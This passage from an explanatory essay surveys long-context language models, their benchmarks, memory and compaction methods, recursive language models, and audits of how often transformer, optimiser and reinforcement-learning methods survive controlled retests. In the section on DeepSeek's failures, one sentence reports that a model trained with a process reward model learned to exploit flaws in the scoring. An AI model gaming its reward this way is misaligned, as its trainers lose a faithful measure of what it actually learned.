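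They also reduced the memory needed. These figures, from three.dev, are for a million tokens and use units of 1,024, which puts Llama 2 at 320 GB instead of 328.

| Model | Main saving | Memory for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B (2023) | None | 2.5 TB |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | Groups of heads share keys and values | 320 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | The model stores keys and values in compressed form | 68.6 GB |
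| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Numbers take one byte instead of two | 46.9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | Several tokens share one entry | 3.4 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | Layers share their stores, and numbers take half a byte | 890 MB |

Designs such as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also make fewer comparisons, because they compare each new token with only a selection of the compressed entries. Researchers had dropped some of these ideas around 2019 because they made the models worse, and took them up again once someone found a way to limit the damage.

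Long context still costs more to run. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured three open models on rented Nvidia chips. Generating a token with the window set to 256,000 tokens cost 3.6 to 7 times as much as with a window of 16,000. Users seldom see this difference because providers usually quote one price per token regardless of prompt length.

### What the companies promised

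| Date | Company and model | Window in tokens | What the company said it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Anthropic, Claude | 100,000 | Answering complex questions across many documents, probably much better than vector search |
| February 2024 | Google, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | Learning a new skill from a long prompt, with no further training |
| August 2024 | Magic, LTM-2-mini | 100 million | Learning from all of a company's code and documentation in the prompt |
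| April 2025 | Meta, Llama 4 Scout | 10 million | Summarising many documents at once and reasoning over very large collections of code |

Others soon put Anthropic's claim more bluntly, saying that long context would make retrieval obsolete. Sellers still make this claim. In December 2026, Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) offered a window of 4 million tokens so that customers could work with entire document collections "without lossy retrieval pipelines".

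Google and Magic went further and claimed that models could learn from their prompts. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, argued that models had learned mainly through training only because contexts were short. Google tested the idea on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. It gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book and a word list in the prompt, and reported that the model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

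None of the four companies said when retrieval or retraining would become unnecessary. They were describing models they had already built, so two years from each announcement seems a generous deadline.

### Accepting a text and using it

The amount of text a model can use reliably is often much smaller than its advertised window, the amount it accepts. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) makes this point in a comparison of models that accept hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. The only long-context results it lists from Meta for Llama 4 Scout are for translation from the Kalamang grammar book and a needle-in-a-haystack test. Meta trained Scout on texts of up to 256,000 tokens, so its advertised window was about forty times as long as its longest training text.

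In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it, then repeats this with different depths and text lengths. In the best-known version, the sentence is a tip about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, and the text is a set of essays on start-ups. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the hidden sentence 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens.

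The needle-in-a-haystack test makes models look better than they are. The planted sentence is easy to find because it doesn't fit the surrounding text and usually shares words with the question. The model also needs only that one sentence, however long the text gets. *SCOUT* (2026) says near-perfect needle scores create an "illusion" that long context is a solved problem.

The reverse task, spotting what is missing from a text, is surprisingly hard. Willison, in *AbsenceBench*, describes an experiment that gives a model a document and a copy with parts removed, and asks what was removed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, scored 96.0 on number sequences but 40.0 on changes to software, probably because attention matches queries to keys and a missing line has no key.

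Other tests removed the needle test's advantages one at a time. *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023), varied the position of the answer. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 20 short passages, about 4,000 tokens in all, of which one answered the question. Accuracy was 75.8% when that passage came first, 63.2% when it came last and 53.8% when it came tenth, which was lower than the 56.1% the model scored with no passages.

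RULER, which Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2024, tests models on more than finding a single item. Its 13 tasks include finding several hidden items, following a value through a chain of variables and picking out the most frequent words. Every model they tested had an advertised context window of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half performed acceptably at that length. GPT-4's score fell from 96.6% at 4,000 tokens to 81.2% at 128,000.

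NoLiMa, from Ali Modarressi and colleagues (2025), removed the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence. The hidden sentence might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. Finding the sentence requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models fell to less than half of their short-text scores.

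All of these tests could be hard for reasons other than length. Chroma's *Context Rot* therefore used easy tasks and changed only the amount of text. The 18 models tested, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, became less reliable as the input grew, even on tasks as simple as copying a long run of repeated words with one different word in it. When answering questions about earlier chats, they did clearly better with about 300 tokens of relevant text than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens. Chroma sells a vector search database and would benefit if long context disappointed, but its results agree with those of the academic tests.

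### Scores at a million tokens in 2026

The most widely reported test at this length is MRCR. The model receives a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, such as asking for a poem about tapirs. It then has to reproduce one of the answers, for example the fifth. The hardest common version has eight identical requests. The scores below come from four websites that collect results: *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), CodingFleet, Aigazine and AnotherWrapper's *OpenAI MRCR v2 8-needle (256K-512K)*.

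| Model | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models before Opus 4.6 | 1 million | about 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 512,000 to 1 million | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% or 78.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 256,000 to 512,000 | 98.5% |

The best model nearly solves this test at up to half a million tokens. At a million, Opus 4.6 closed a little over 70% of the gap between earlier Claude models and a perfect score. Progress has been uneven, and Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as the model it replaced. Two years after Google announced a million-token window, Gemini 3 Pro reproduced the right answer only about a quarter of the time at that length. On this measure, Google had fallen short of its promise, while Anthropic had come much closer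 by the same date.

GraphWalks is harder because the items depend on one another. The prompt lists the connections in a large network whose points have meaningless names, and the model has to list every point reachable from a given start in a certain number of steps. On prompts of 256,000 to a million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0%, Opus 4.6 scored 38.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 21.4%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model. Half the problems are too long for the version of the model that customers can use, according to *Section 6* of the summary.

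The gap is much wider when an answer depends on most of the text. *CorpusQA* (2026) asks questions about whole collections of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 with 128,000 tokens and 50.7 with a million, and the open model MiniMax-M1 fell to 11.6. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) explains such results by how the work grows with the length of the text. In a needle test, the work hardly grows. In OOLONG, where the model has to classify nearly every line and add up the results, it grows in proportion to the length. In OOLONG-Pairs, a version made for the paper, the model has to consider nearly every pair of entries, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work.

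GPT-5 scored 44.0 on OOLONG with 131,000 tokens, but only 0.1 out of 100 on OOLONG-Pairs with 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of its context window. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that the scores of later models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, also collapsed as its artificial tasks became more complex, even though every task was 128,000 tokens long. The usable context length depends on the task, so a single figure for it is misleading.

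It is harder to establish how much of this is still true of the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists only one test under long context, ProgramBench. Subquadratic reports that its specialised model scores 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens. But when Belcak and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol the full text of RULER problems at 256,000 and 500,000 tokens, well within its window of 1.05 million, the model recalled only 65.5% of the answers. The best models have therefore closed most of the gap in finding a few items, but other recent models have not. The gap in combining information from all over a text was still large in the first half of 2026.

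### Three things called memory

Suppose an accountant corrects an AI assistant on Monday, telling it to file one client's train fares under "site visits", not "travel". The assistant could get this right on Friday in three ways.

If the correction is still in the context window, the model has the accountant's exact words, along with everything else from the week, but may not pick them out. It also has to process the text again for every reply. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2, which has a million-token window, at $8 per million input tokens, with a 98% discount for text that the provider has recently stored. Filling the window once costs $8, and each further reply costs at least 16 cents for the old text alone. For an agent that takes a hundred steps, rereading would add another $16.

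The assistant may instead have written a note to a file, which the scaffold adds to the prompt on Friday. Notes take little compute and can be kept indefinitely, and the accountant can open the file and fix a mistake. But a note contains only what the model recorded on Monday, and a person or program has to load the right note at the right time, which becomes a retrieval problem when there are thousands of notes.

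Third, the developer may have trained the model on the correction, which changes its weights. The knowledge then takes up no room in the prompt, and the model may apply it to similar cases that nobody mentioned, such as ferry tickets. When a model keeps learning this way during use, researchers call it continual learning. It is difficult because new training tends to damage older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A provider would also need separate weights for each client, or one client's habits would affect how the model handles another's books. Deleting a fact from the weights is also much harder than deleting it from a file.

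Long context is memory only in the first sense. Advertising for it often suggests the third.

### Summaries and saved files

Most agents now deliberately keep their prompts short. The most common method is compaction. When the conversation reaches a set length, the model writes a summary, and the scaffold starts a new conversation with the original task and the summary. Claude Code does this automatically. In *Don't trust large context windows*, the developer Garrit (2026) complains that the summary comes too late, because by then the model has already lost track of the conversation. He assumes a model is reliable for about the first 100,000 tokens and prefers to write the notes for the next session himself.

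Belcak and colleagues tested compaction with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, including software repairs and research questions. They limited the context to between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens, depending on the task. Compared with keeping the full history, compaction changed accuracy by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Opus and −3.3 to +4.4 points for GPT. They then had the models write a new summary after every action, which is close to restarting an agent with a fresh context at each step. On repairs to real software, Opus scored 70.2% this way and 70.0% with its full history, while GPT scored 82.4% and 84.4%, respectively.

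Compaction worked less well for weaker models. The open model Qwen 3 Coder Next dropped from 53.0% to 3.6% on software repairs when its context was limited to 16,000 tokens, mostly because its long outputs left little room for progress between summaries. Compaction also doesn't necessarily save users money today. Belcak and colleagues estimate savings of between 2 and 9 times, but they assume that providers would charge less for short contexts. At list prices, Opus cost more with compaction than without it in all four settings of a test of command-line work.

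A summary always loses some information. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses coins and later has to report the result of the 57th toss. No summary of fixed size can hold every toss, so they propose saving the complete record in a file where the agent can look up what it needs.

In a test of the same approach on long documents, the scaffold put the text in files, and the model searched for words and read extracts of at most 8,000 characters at a time. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, GPT 5.6 Sol's recall on RULER rose from 65.5% to 96.4%. Word search is very good at finding needles, so this result overstates the method's value, much as the needle test overstates the value of long context. On LongBench v2, a set of questions about realistic long documents, the score rose only from 70.8% to 72.6%.

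Some of their other comparisons are less fair. On LOONG, where each question depends on several reports, legal cases or papers, GPT 5.6 Sol's average score rose from 79.3 with the full text to 84.6 when it searched the files. But it wrote fewer than a hundred tokens per question on average with the full text and about 3,900 when searching, so part of the gain may come from having worked on the question for longer. Even so, a general model with a small context did about as well as Subquadratic's long-context model, SubQ Savant, did with its own method. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning across documents, GPT 5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and SubQ Savant scored 84.5%. On LongBench v2, GPT 5.6 Sol scored 72.6% and SubQ Savant scored 68%.

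### Recursive language models

Keyword search can't answer a question that depends on every line of a text. Zhang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed recursive language models for such questions.

1. The scaffold stores the user's text as a variable in a programming environment. The main model receives only the question, the length of the text, a short sample and instructions for reaching the rest.
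2. The model writes code to inspect the text, for example by printing a few lines or cutting it into pieces.
3. Its code can call a language model on any piece. A short program can loop over a thousand pieces and make a thousand calls.
4. Each call works in its own small context and returns only its answer, which the environment stores in another variable.
5. The main model sees brief extracts of the results, writes more code if necessary, and finally sets a variable that holds the answer.

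The table shows scores with GPT-5 as the main model. The coding agent is OpenCode, an open-source program, which receives the text in a file. "Levels" means how many layers deep calls can be nested.

| Method | Questions on code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Research questions (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
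| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, calls switched off | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, one level | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the research questions because the texts were more than twenty times as long as its context window. On those questions and the ones about code, an ordinary coding agent did slightly better than the one-level recursive model, so nearly all the gain came from moving the text out of the prompt. The recursive calls helped more on the other two sets. One level of calls raised the system's score from 36.0 to 56.0 on OOLONG and from 43.9 to 58.0 on OOLONG-Pairs, and three levels raised the OOLONG-Pairs score to 76.0. OOLONG-Pairs has just 20 questions, so the gain from the first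 level could be luck. Even without the calls, the system scored far higher on that set than the coding agent, so most of its lead there came from other parts of the design.

The method also depends on how well the model programs. With Qwen3-Coder, a weaker open model, the score on OOLONG fell from 48.0 with one level to 32.0 with three, because the model often made coding mistakes and each extra level gave it more chances to make them. A research question cost $0.99 on average, while just feeding the text to the smaller GPT-5-mini would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. But some runs went wrong and cost several times the average.

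These results are evidence against the idea that long context would replace retrieval. The most successful systems search, select and read in small portions, much as agentic retrieval does.

### Can long context stand in for continual learning?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that current models lack the ability to improve on the job, which is what makes human employees useful. He compares this to teaching the saxophone through notes. One student plays once, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries. No student learns to play this way, however good the notes become. Patel grants that models learn within a session, but he expects written summaries of that experience to work poorly outside fields like software, where most of what matters is already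 text.

By contrast, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in a February 2026 interview that a million tokens can hold what a person would take days or weeks to read, and that longer windows are mainly an engineering problem. On this view, models that learn well from their prompts may not need to change their weights on the job.

The arithmetic supports Amodei on reading. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours at 250 words a minute, which is more than most new employees read in their first week. But it is a much smaller record of work. In experiments by Belcak and colleagues, an agent with its full history typically used 18,000 to 32,000 tokens to repair one software fault, so a million-token window would hold the record of roughly 30 to 55 such repairs. A human programmer with a year's experience draws on far more than that, though much of an agent's record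 is output not worth remembering.

Whether a model really learns from its prompt is harder to settle, and Kalamang is the best example for both sides. Gemini 1.5 Pro could translate the language even though it was practically absent from the model's training, which looks like learning. But LongBench v2 also has a question about Kalamang, which comes with a 19,000-line grammar. When Belcak and colleagues ran an agent on it, the agent searched for a word from the sentence and read a 36-line passage around it, which is closer to looking words up than to learning the language. An employer may not care about the difference if the translations are the same, but it will matter to someone who needs a fluent interpreter.

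Qiu (2026) argues in *Context Scaling* that many failures of AI products happen because the system never recorded some fact about the user or the project, distorted it, or failed to select it for the model. Neither a longer window nor continual learning helps with a fact the system never recorded. Qiu proposes treating the supply of context as a separate investment, alongside training and the computation used to produce an answer.

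Some researchers are now trying a mixture, training the model to manage its notes. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to work recursively on MRCR problems with two identical requests and 64,000 tokens, and the skill carried over to problems with eight requests and a million tokens. Belcak and colleagues suggest training models to keep a written description of their progress and work from that alone. The weights would then hold a general skill of note-keeping, while the notes held the facts of a particular job. This would be enough for the accountant's train fares, but Patel's objection would still apply to anything the model can't put into words.

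## How often proposed methods survive controlled tests

Four disappointing methods can't show how often new methods disappoint, because a list of failures is as selective as a list of landmark successes. Estimating a success rate requires testing both successful and failed methods in the same way. A few research groups have run such tests, mostly on changes to a language model's design or training. They reimplement published methods in one codebase and compare each with the same baseline.

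### Transformer variants in 2021

Researchers proposed many modifications to the transformer after 2017, but the most widely used models adopted few of them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt dozens of these modifications at Google for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021).

The baseline was a slightly updated version of the original transformer, with 223 million parameters. For each variant, the researchers changed one part of the network, left nearly all the training settings alone, and kept either the number of parameters or the amount of calculation about the same. They trained each model to fill in missing stretches of text, using about 34 billion tokens from the web. They then measured its loss on new text, which is lower when the model gives the correct words more probability, and trained it further on language understanding,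 summarising and answering factual questions. They also trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German.

Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Narang and colleagues don't give a total, but their results allow a count. Of 51 variants, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline, and only six beat it on the loss and on all four tasks:

- GeGLU, ReGLU and SwiGLU are activation functions, the rules that turn a unit's input into its output. All three compute two sets of values and use one to control how much of the other gets through.
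- RMS normalisation is a simpler way to keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range. It also made training about 5% faster.
- The mixture-of-experts transformer and the Switch Transformer contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. They had three and five times as many parameters as the baseline but needed about the same amount of calculation.

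Six of 51 is 12%. The six could also be counted as three ideas, because the activation functions are closely related and so are the two expert designs. But the failures also include near-duplicates, such as several versions of a design called Synthesizer.

All three ideas have lasted. SwiGLU and RMS normalisation are part of the standard design of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and DeepSeek's large models use mixtures of experts. Passing this test in 2021 was evidently a good sign that a method would last, although the published results may also have encouraged developers to adopt these methods.

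To check whether their test had been unfair to the methods that lost, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. The team also tried to improve the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, by adjusting its settings. Only two of 25 configurations did better than the first attempt. The best one lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182.

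Several of the successful methods came from the codebase that Narang and colleagues used for their tests. The team suspects that many gains depend on details of the software in which the inventor first measured them.

### An update with larger models

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with a new set of methods. They tested 19 modifications, though they count 20 because they include the unmodified baseline. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters, was trained on about 23 billion tokens, and was scored by its average accuracy on 12 standard tests.

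Training results depend partly on chance, because a number called the seed determines the model's random starting weights and the random order in which it reads its data. Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline with three seeds and got 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. The standard deviation of these scores is 0.21 points, so a modification that beats their average by 0.2 points may have done so by chance. A lead of more than two standard deviations, about 0.4 points, is stronger evidence, because a modification with no effect would land that far above or below the baseline only about 5% of the time.

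But if all 19 modifications were useless, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each modification then needs a result that luck would produce only 0.26% of the time, which here means a lead of about three standard deviations, or 0.6 points.

Six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, and two of them passed the corrected threshold. Softpick, which beat the baseline by 0.9 points, changes attention so that any token that would get less than an average share of the weight gets none. HybridNorm, which beat it by 0.7 points, changes where the network rescales its numbers. Seven modifications were indistinguishable from the baseline and six were worse, one of them by 16 points.

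Zhao and colleagues then tested 12 of the modifications in models with 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm failed because its values grew out of control early in training with all three seeds. Softpick finished training and still beat the baseline, making it the only one of the 19 modifications to pass both tests.

One in 19 is about 5%, but that probably understates how many of the modifications help. The Bonferroni correction reduces false positives, but it also rejects many small gains that are real. Seven modifications that had beaten the baseline by any margin at 1.2 billion parameters completed training at 3 billion, and all seven beat it again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The one with the largest gain at 3 billion had not passed even the uncorrected significance threshold in the smaller test.

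Zhao and colleagues trained the 3-billion baseline only once, and an unlucky run would make all seven methods look good. But luck could produce a 0.9-point gap only if results varied much more between runs at this size than at 1.2 billion. A bigger problem is that three of the seven methods include the same technique, QK-Norm, so they aren't seven separate ideas.

Softpick's success is also less certain than it looks, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. Zhao and colleagues ran Softpick with three seeds too, and used a statistical test that allows for this uncertainty. Chance would produce such a difference 0.53% of the time, which misses the corrected threshold of 0.26%. They consider the correction unnecessary because this test covers a single method. But they chose Softpick for extra runs because it was the strongest modification of its type, so some correction seems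 appropriate.

Depending on the standard, then, the number of useful modifications lies somewhere between zero and about seven. None added as much as two points.

### Gains that grow with scale

Models of 1.2 and 3 billion parameters are small by current standards, and the best test of how model size affects a gain used even smaller ones. Gundlach and colleagues, whose definition of compute-equivalent gain appeared earlier, tried to identify which inventions made training more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained transformers with and without particular improvements and compared them with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time.

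Most single improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold compute saving over the LSTM, but a model with all the improvements achieved only a 7.9-fold saving, probably because the improvements overlap. If two changes both make training more stable, the second has less instability left to remove. Multiplying the gains claimed in a series of papers will therefore tend to overestimate progress.

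By contrast, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the trend to about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. For 2023, they estimate a factor of 352 between the LSTM and an early transformer.

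A second change whose value grew with scale was in how to split extra training compute between bigger models and more text. An influential 2020 guideline put too much into bigger models. The 2022 "Chinchilla" guideline increases model size and the amount of text equally, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023.

They put the total gain at 3,360. Because gains multiply, they divide up its logarithm:

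ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Two changes thus account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, and the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues include combine to a factor of only 2.6. These figures are large extrapolations, since their biggest model had 29 million parameters. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when they made the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's trends 25% larger or smaller. But a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap, because researchers have spent far more effort on tuning transformers.

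A gain that grows with scale can look like a failure in a small test. Suppose that the avoidable part of a model's loss falls with training compute C as a × C^(−α) for an old method and as b × C^(−β) for a new one. The compute-equivalent gain is then

f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

where k depends on a, b and β. If α is 0.07 and β is 0.10, the gain is proportional to C^0.3, so it doubles each time compute grows tenfold. Suppose also that the two methods happen to tie at 10¹⁸ operations.

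| Compute with the old method (operations) | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.5 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2 |
| 10²⁰ | 4 |
| 10²² | 16 |

A researcher with a budget of 10¹⁷ operations would find that the new method needs twice as much compute as the old one and would sensibly drop it, even though the same method would be a breakthrough at 10²² operations.

Something like this nearly happened with reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to teach a pretrained model to reason. The company first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which repeatedly failed to improve on AIME problems and tended to become repetitive as their answers got longer. The method worked with models of 32 billion parameters and more. The largest, with 671 billion, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on AIME.

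An audit limited to 7-billion-parameter models could have classed one of the landmark methods of 2024 as a failure. But the method's success seems to depend on how capable the model is to begin with, not just on its size. When DeepSeek applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics, the model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary chat-trained version.

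Gains that grow with scale can also make invention look faster than it is. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with a larger budget. The developer's compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who reads the 63% as a rate of discovery would be mistaken, because the developer has invented nothing.

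### Optimisers and the weak baseline

Some gains shrink as models grow. An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training, and the standard choice for language models is AdamW. Papers on newer optimisers often claim that these reach AdamW's loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

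They found that many of the claims relied on comparisons with a badly tuned optimiser. Several papers had trained AdamW with settings borrowed from GPT-3. Changing just one of those settings, the learning rate, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. (The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to the weights.) A new optimiser could therefore appear to double the speed of training without being any better than AdamW.

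Optimisers work best at different settings, so giving them all the same ones can still make a comparison unfair. The best value for weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimiser. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimiser separately. Seven of the ten were still faster than AdamW on models of up to about 500 million parameters, but none was more than 1.4 times as fast. At 1.2 billion parameters, the three alternatives they tested were only about 1.1 times as fast, and their models did no better on standard tests.

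In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute that newer optimisers lose their speed advantage as models grow. They worked out how the settings of three of them, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, should change with model size. With those rules, all three stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the wrong rules were used.

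The sensitivity of these comparisons helps explain the disagreement. If loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute, a small percentage change in loss corresponds to a percentage change in compute 1/α times as large. Qiu and colleagues note that α can be as low as 0.05 for language models, so a 2% difference in loss looks like a 40% difference in compute. A slightly wrong setting can therefore make a 1.4× speedup appear or disappear.

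Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings for their largest models from smaller ones. They checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW, so they might have missed a poor prediction for Muon. Muon can work at much larger sizes, since a variant of it was used to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Neither team found the doubling that earlier papers had reported, but it is still unclear whether the gain at the scale they tested is nearer 10% or 40%.

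In the transformer tests, Zhao and colleagues gave every modification the same settings, because tuning each one would have given some an advantage. But those settings suit an ordinary transformer. HybridNorm might have survived at 3 billion parameters with a lower learning rate. HyperConnections, which adds extra paths between layers, did badly in their test, but the favourable report on it came from a far larger model, and their software could not support the full design. A failure in such a test means that a method doesn't work as a drop-in replacement, which matters a good deal to a busy developer but doesn't show that the method would fail under other conditions.

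### Reinforcement learning for mathematics

After DeepSeek released its reasoning models in January 2025, many groups tried to improve on them. They often started with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, which had been trained on solutions written by DeepSeek's R1 model. They trained it further with reinforcement learning and reported higher scores in mathematics. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested the results in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*.

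Many of the original claims rested on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. A reasoning model's output is also partly random, so its score changes from run to run. Across 20 runs, the standard deviation was between 5 and 15 points on the smaller tests. Changing the computer shifted one model's score by up to 8 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on each of the smaller tests. They retested six projects that had tried to raise accuracy in DeepSeek's small models, leaving out one that aimed for shorter answers. Only DeepScaleR produced a robust gain, raising the score from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025. Two others, II-Thought and FastCuRL, did better on the 2024 problems but gained much less on the 2025 ones, which suggests that their developers had fitted them to the older test. The remaining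 three showed no significant gain, including Open-RS, whose developers had reported gains of 10% to 15%.

FastCuRL scored slightly higher than DeepScaleR on three of the six tests. Still, most of the reported improvements were no larger than the noise.

Reinforcement learning itself did much better than these refinements. When groups applied it to models that had not yet learned to reason, the gains were large enough to survive retesting. Oat-Zero, for example, raised a small model's score on MATH-500 from 51.7% to 73.5%, though ordinary instruction training did about as well. Training on worked solutions from stronger models was more reliable. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for the model it started from.

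### The failures DeepSeek published

Nearly every method in these audits had already succeeded in its inventors' own experiments. Researchers seldom publish ideas that fail at that stage, especially when a company paid for the experiments. *DeepSeek-R1* is a rare exception, because its appendix describes two failed attempts.

In the first attempt, DeepSeek trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of just the final answer, so that the model being trained can learn where it went wrong. But it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to judge whether a step is correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. The process reward model was good at picking the best of several finished answers, but in large-scale training its benefits didn't justify the extra computation.

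The other attempt used Monte Carlo tree search, the technique that helped AlphaGo beat professional Go players. The search explores many possible sequences of moves, and a second network, the value model, estimates how promising each position is. DeepSeek split answers into steps and searched over those. Text allows far more continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek had to limit how many the search could explore, and the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also struggled to train a value model that could judge unfinished reasoning. As with process rewards, the search could improve answers from a finished model, but it did not keep improving the model itself.

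DeepSeek warns that these failures don't prove the methods can't work, and other researchers have gone back to one of them, tree search. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes a modified version that collects both correct and incorrect solutions for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's appendix shows that some attempts failed during the development of a successful model, which no list of landmarks would suggest. But it doesn't include the number of other ideas DeepSeek tried, so we can't calculate a success rate from it.

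### A hit rate for modest changes

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a hit.

| Methods tested | Some gain | A stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer variants (Narang and colleagues) | 15 of 51 had a lower loss | 6 of 51 were better on all five measures |
| Transformer modifications (Zhao and colleagues) | 6 of 19 led by more than two standard deviations | 1 of 19 passed the correction and trained at 3 billion parameters |
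| Optimisers (Wen and colleagues) | 7 of 10 were faster than AdamW | 0 of 10 doubled its speed |
| Reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's small models (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 3 of 6 improved at least one test | 1 of 6 improved consistently |

Between about 30% and 70% of these methods do some good, and between 0% and 17% pass a demanding test. For changes to the transformer, where the evidence is best, a reasonable range for passing the demanding test is 5% to 12%. These estimates are very uncertain because the samples are small. Even if the 19 modifications were a random sample, one success would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 25%.

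Zhao and colleagues chose the methods to cover different parts of the network and required enough published detail to rebuild each one, so the methods were not a random sample. This probably favours better-known methods, which may be better than average and so raise the survival rate. Unfair settings and small models lower it, so the measured rate could be too high or too low.

These rates apply to published adjustments to a design that already works. A new activation function usually came with a claimed gain of a few percent, and few people expected it to start a new stage of AI. Agent loops and million-token context windows came with much larger promises and far more money and public attention. That attention might raise the success rate of such methods, because thousands of people work on fixing them, but the size of the promises should lower it. None of the audits can show which effect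 is stronger.

Some large changes pass controlled tests easily, notably the transformer, in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and reinforcement learning for reasoning. But both were already famous successes when researchers chose to test them, so counting them as hits would reintroduce survivorship bias.

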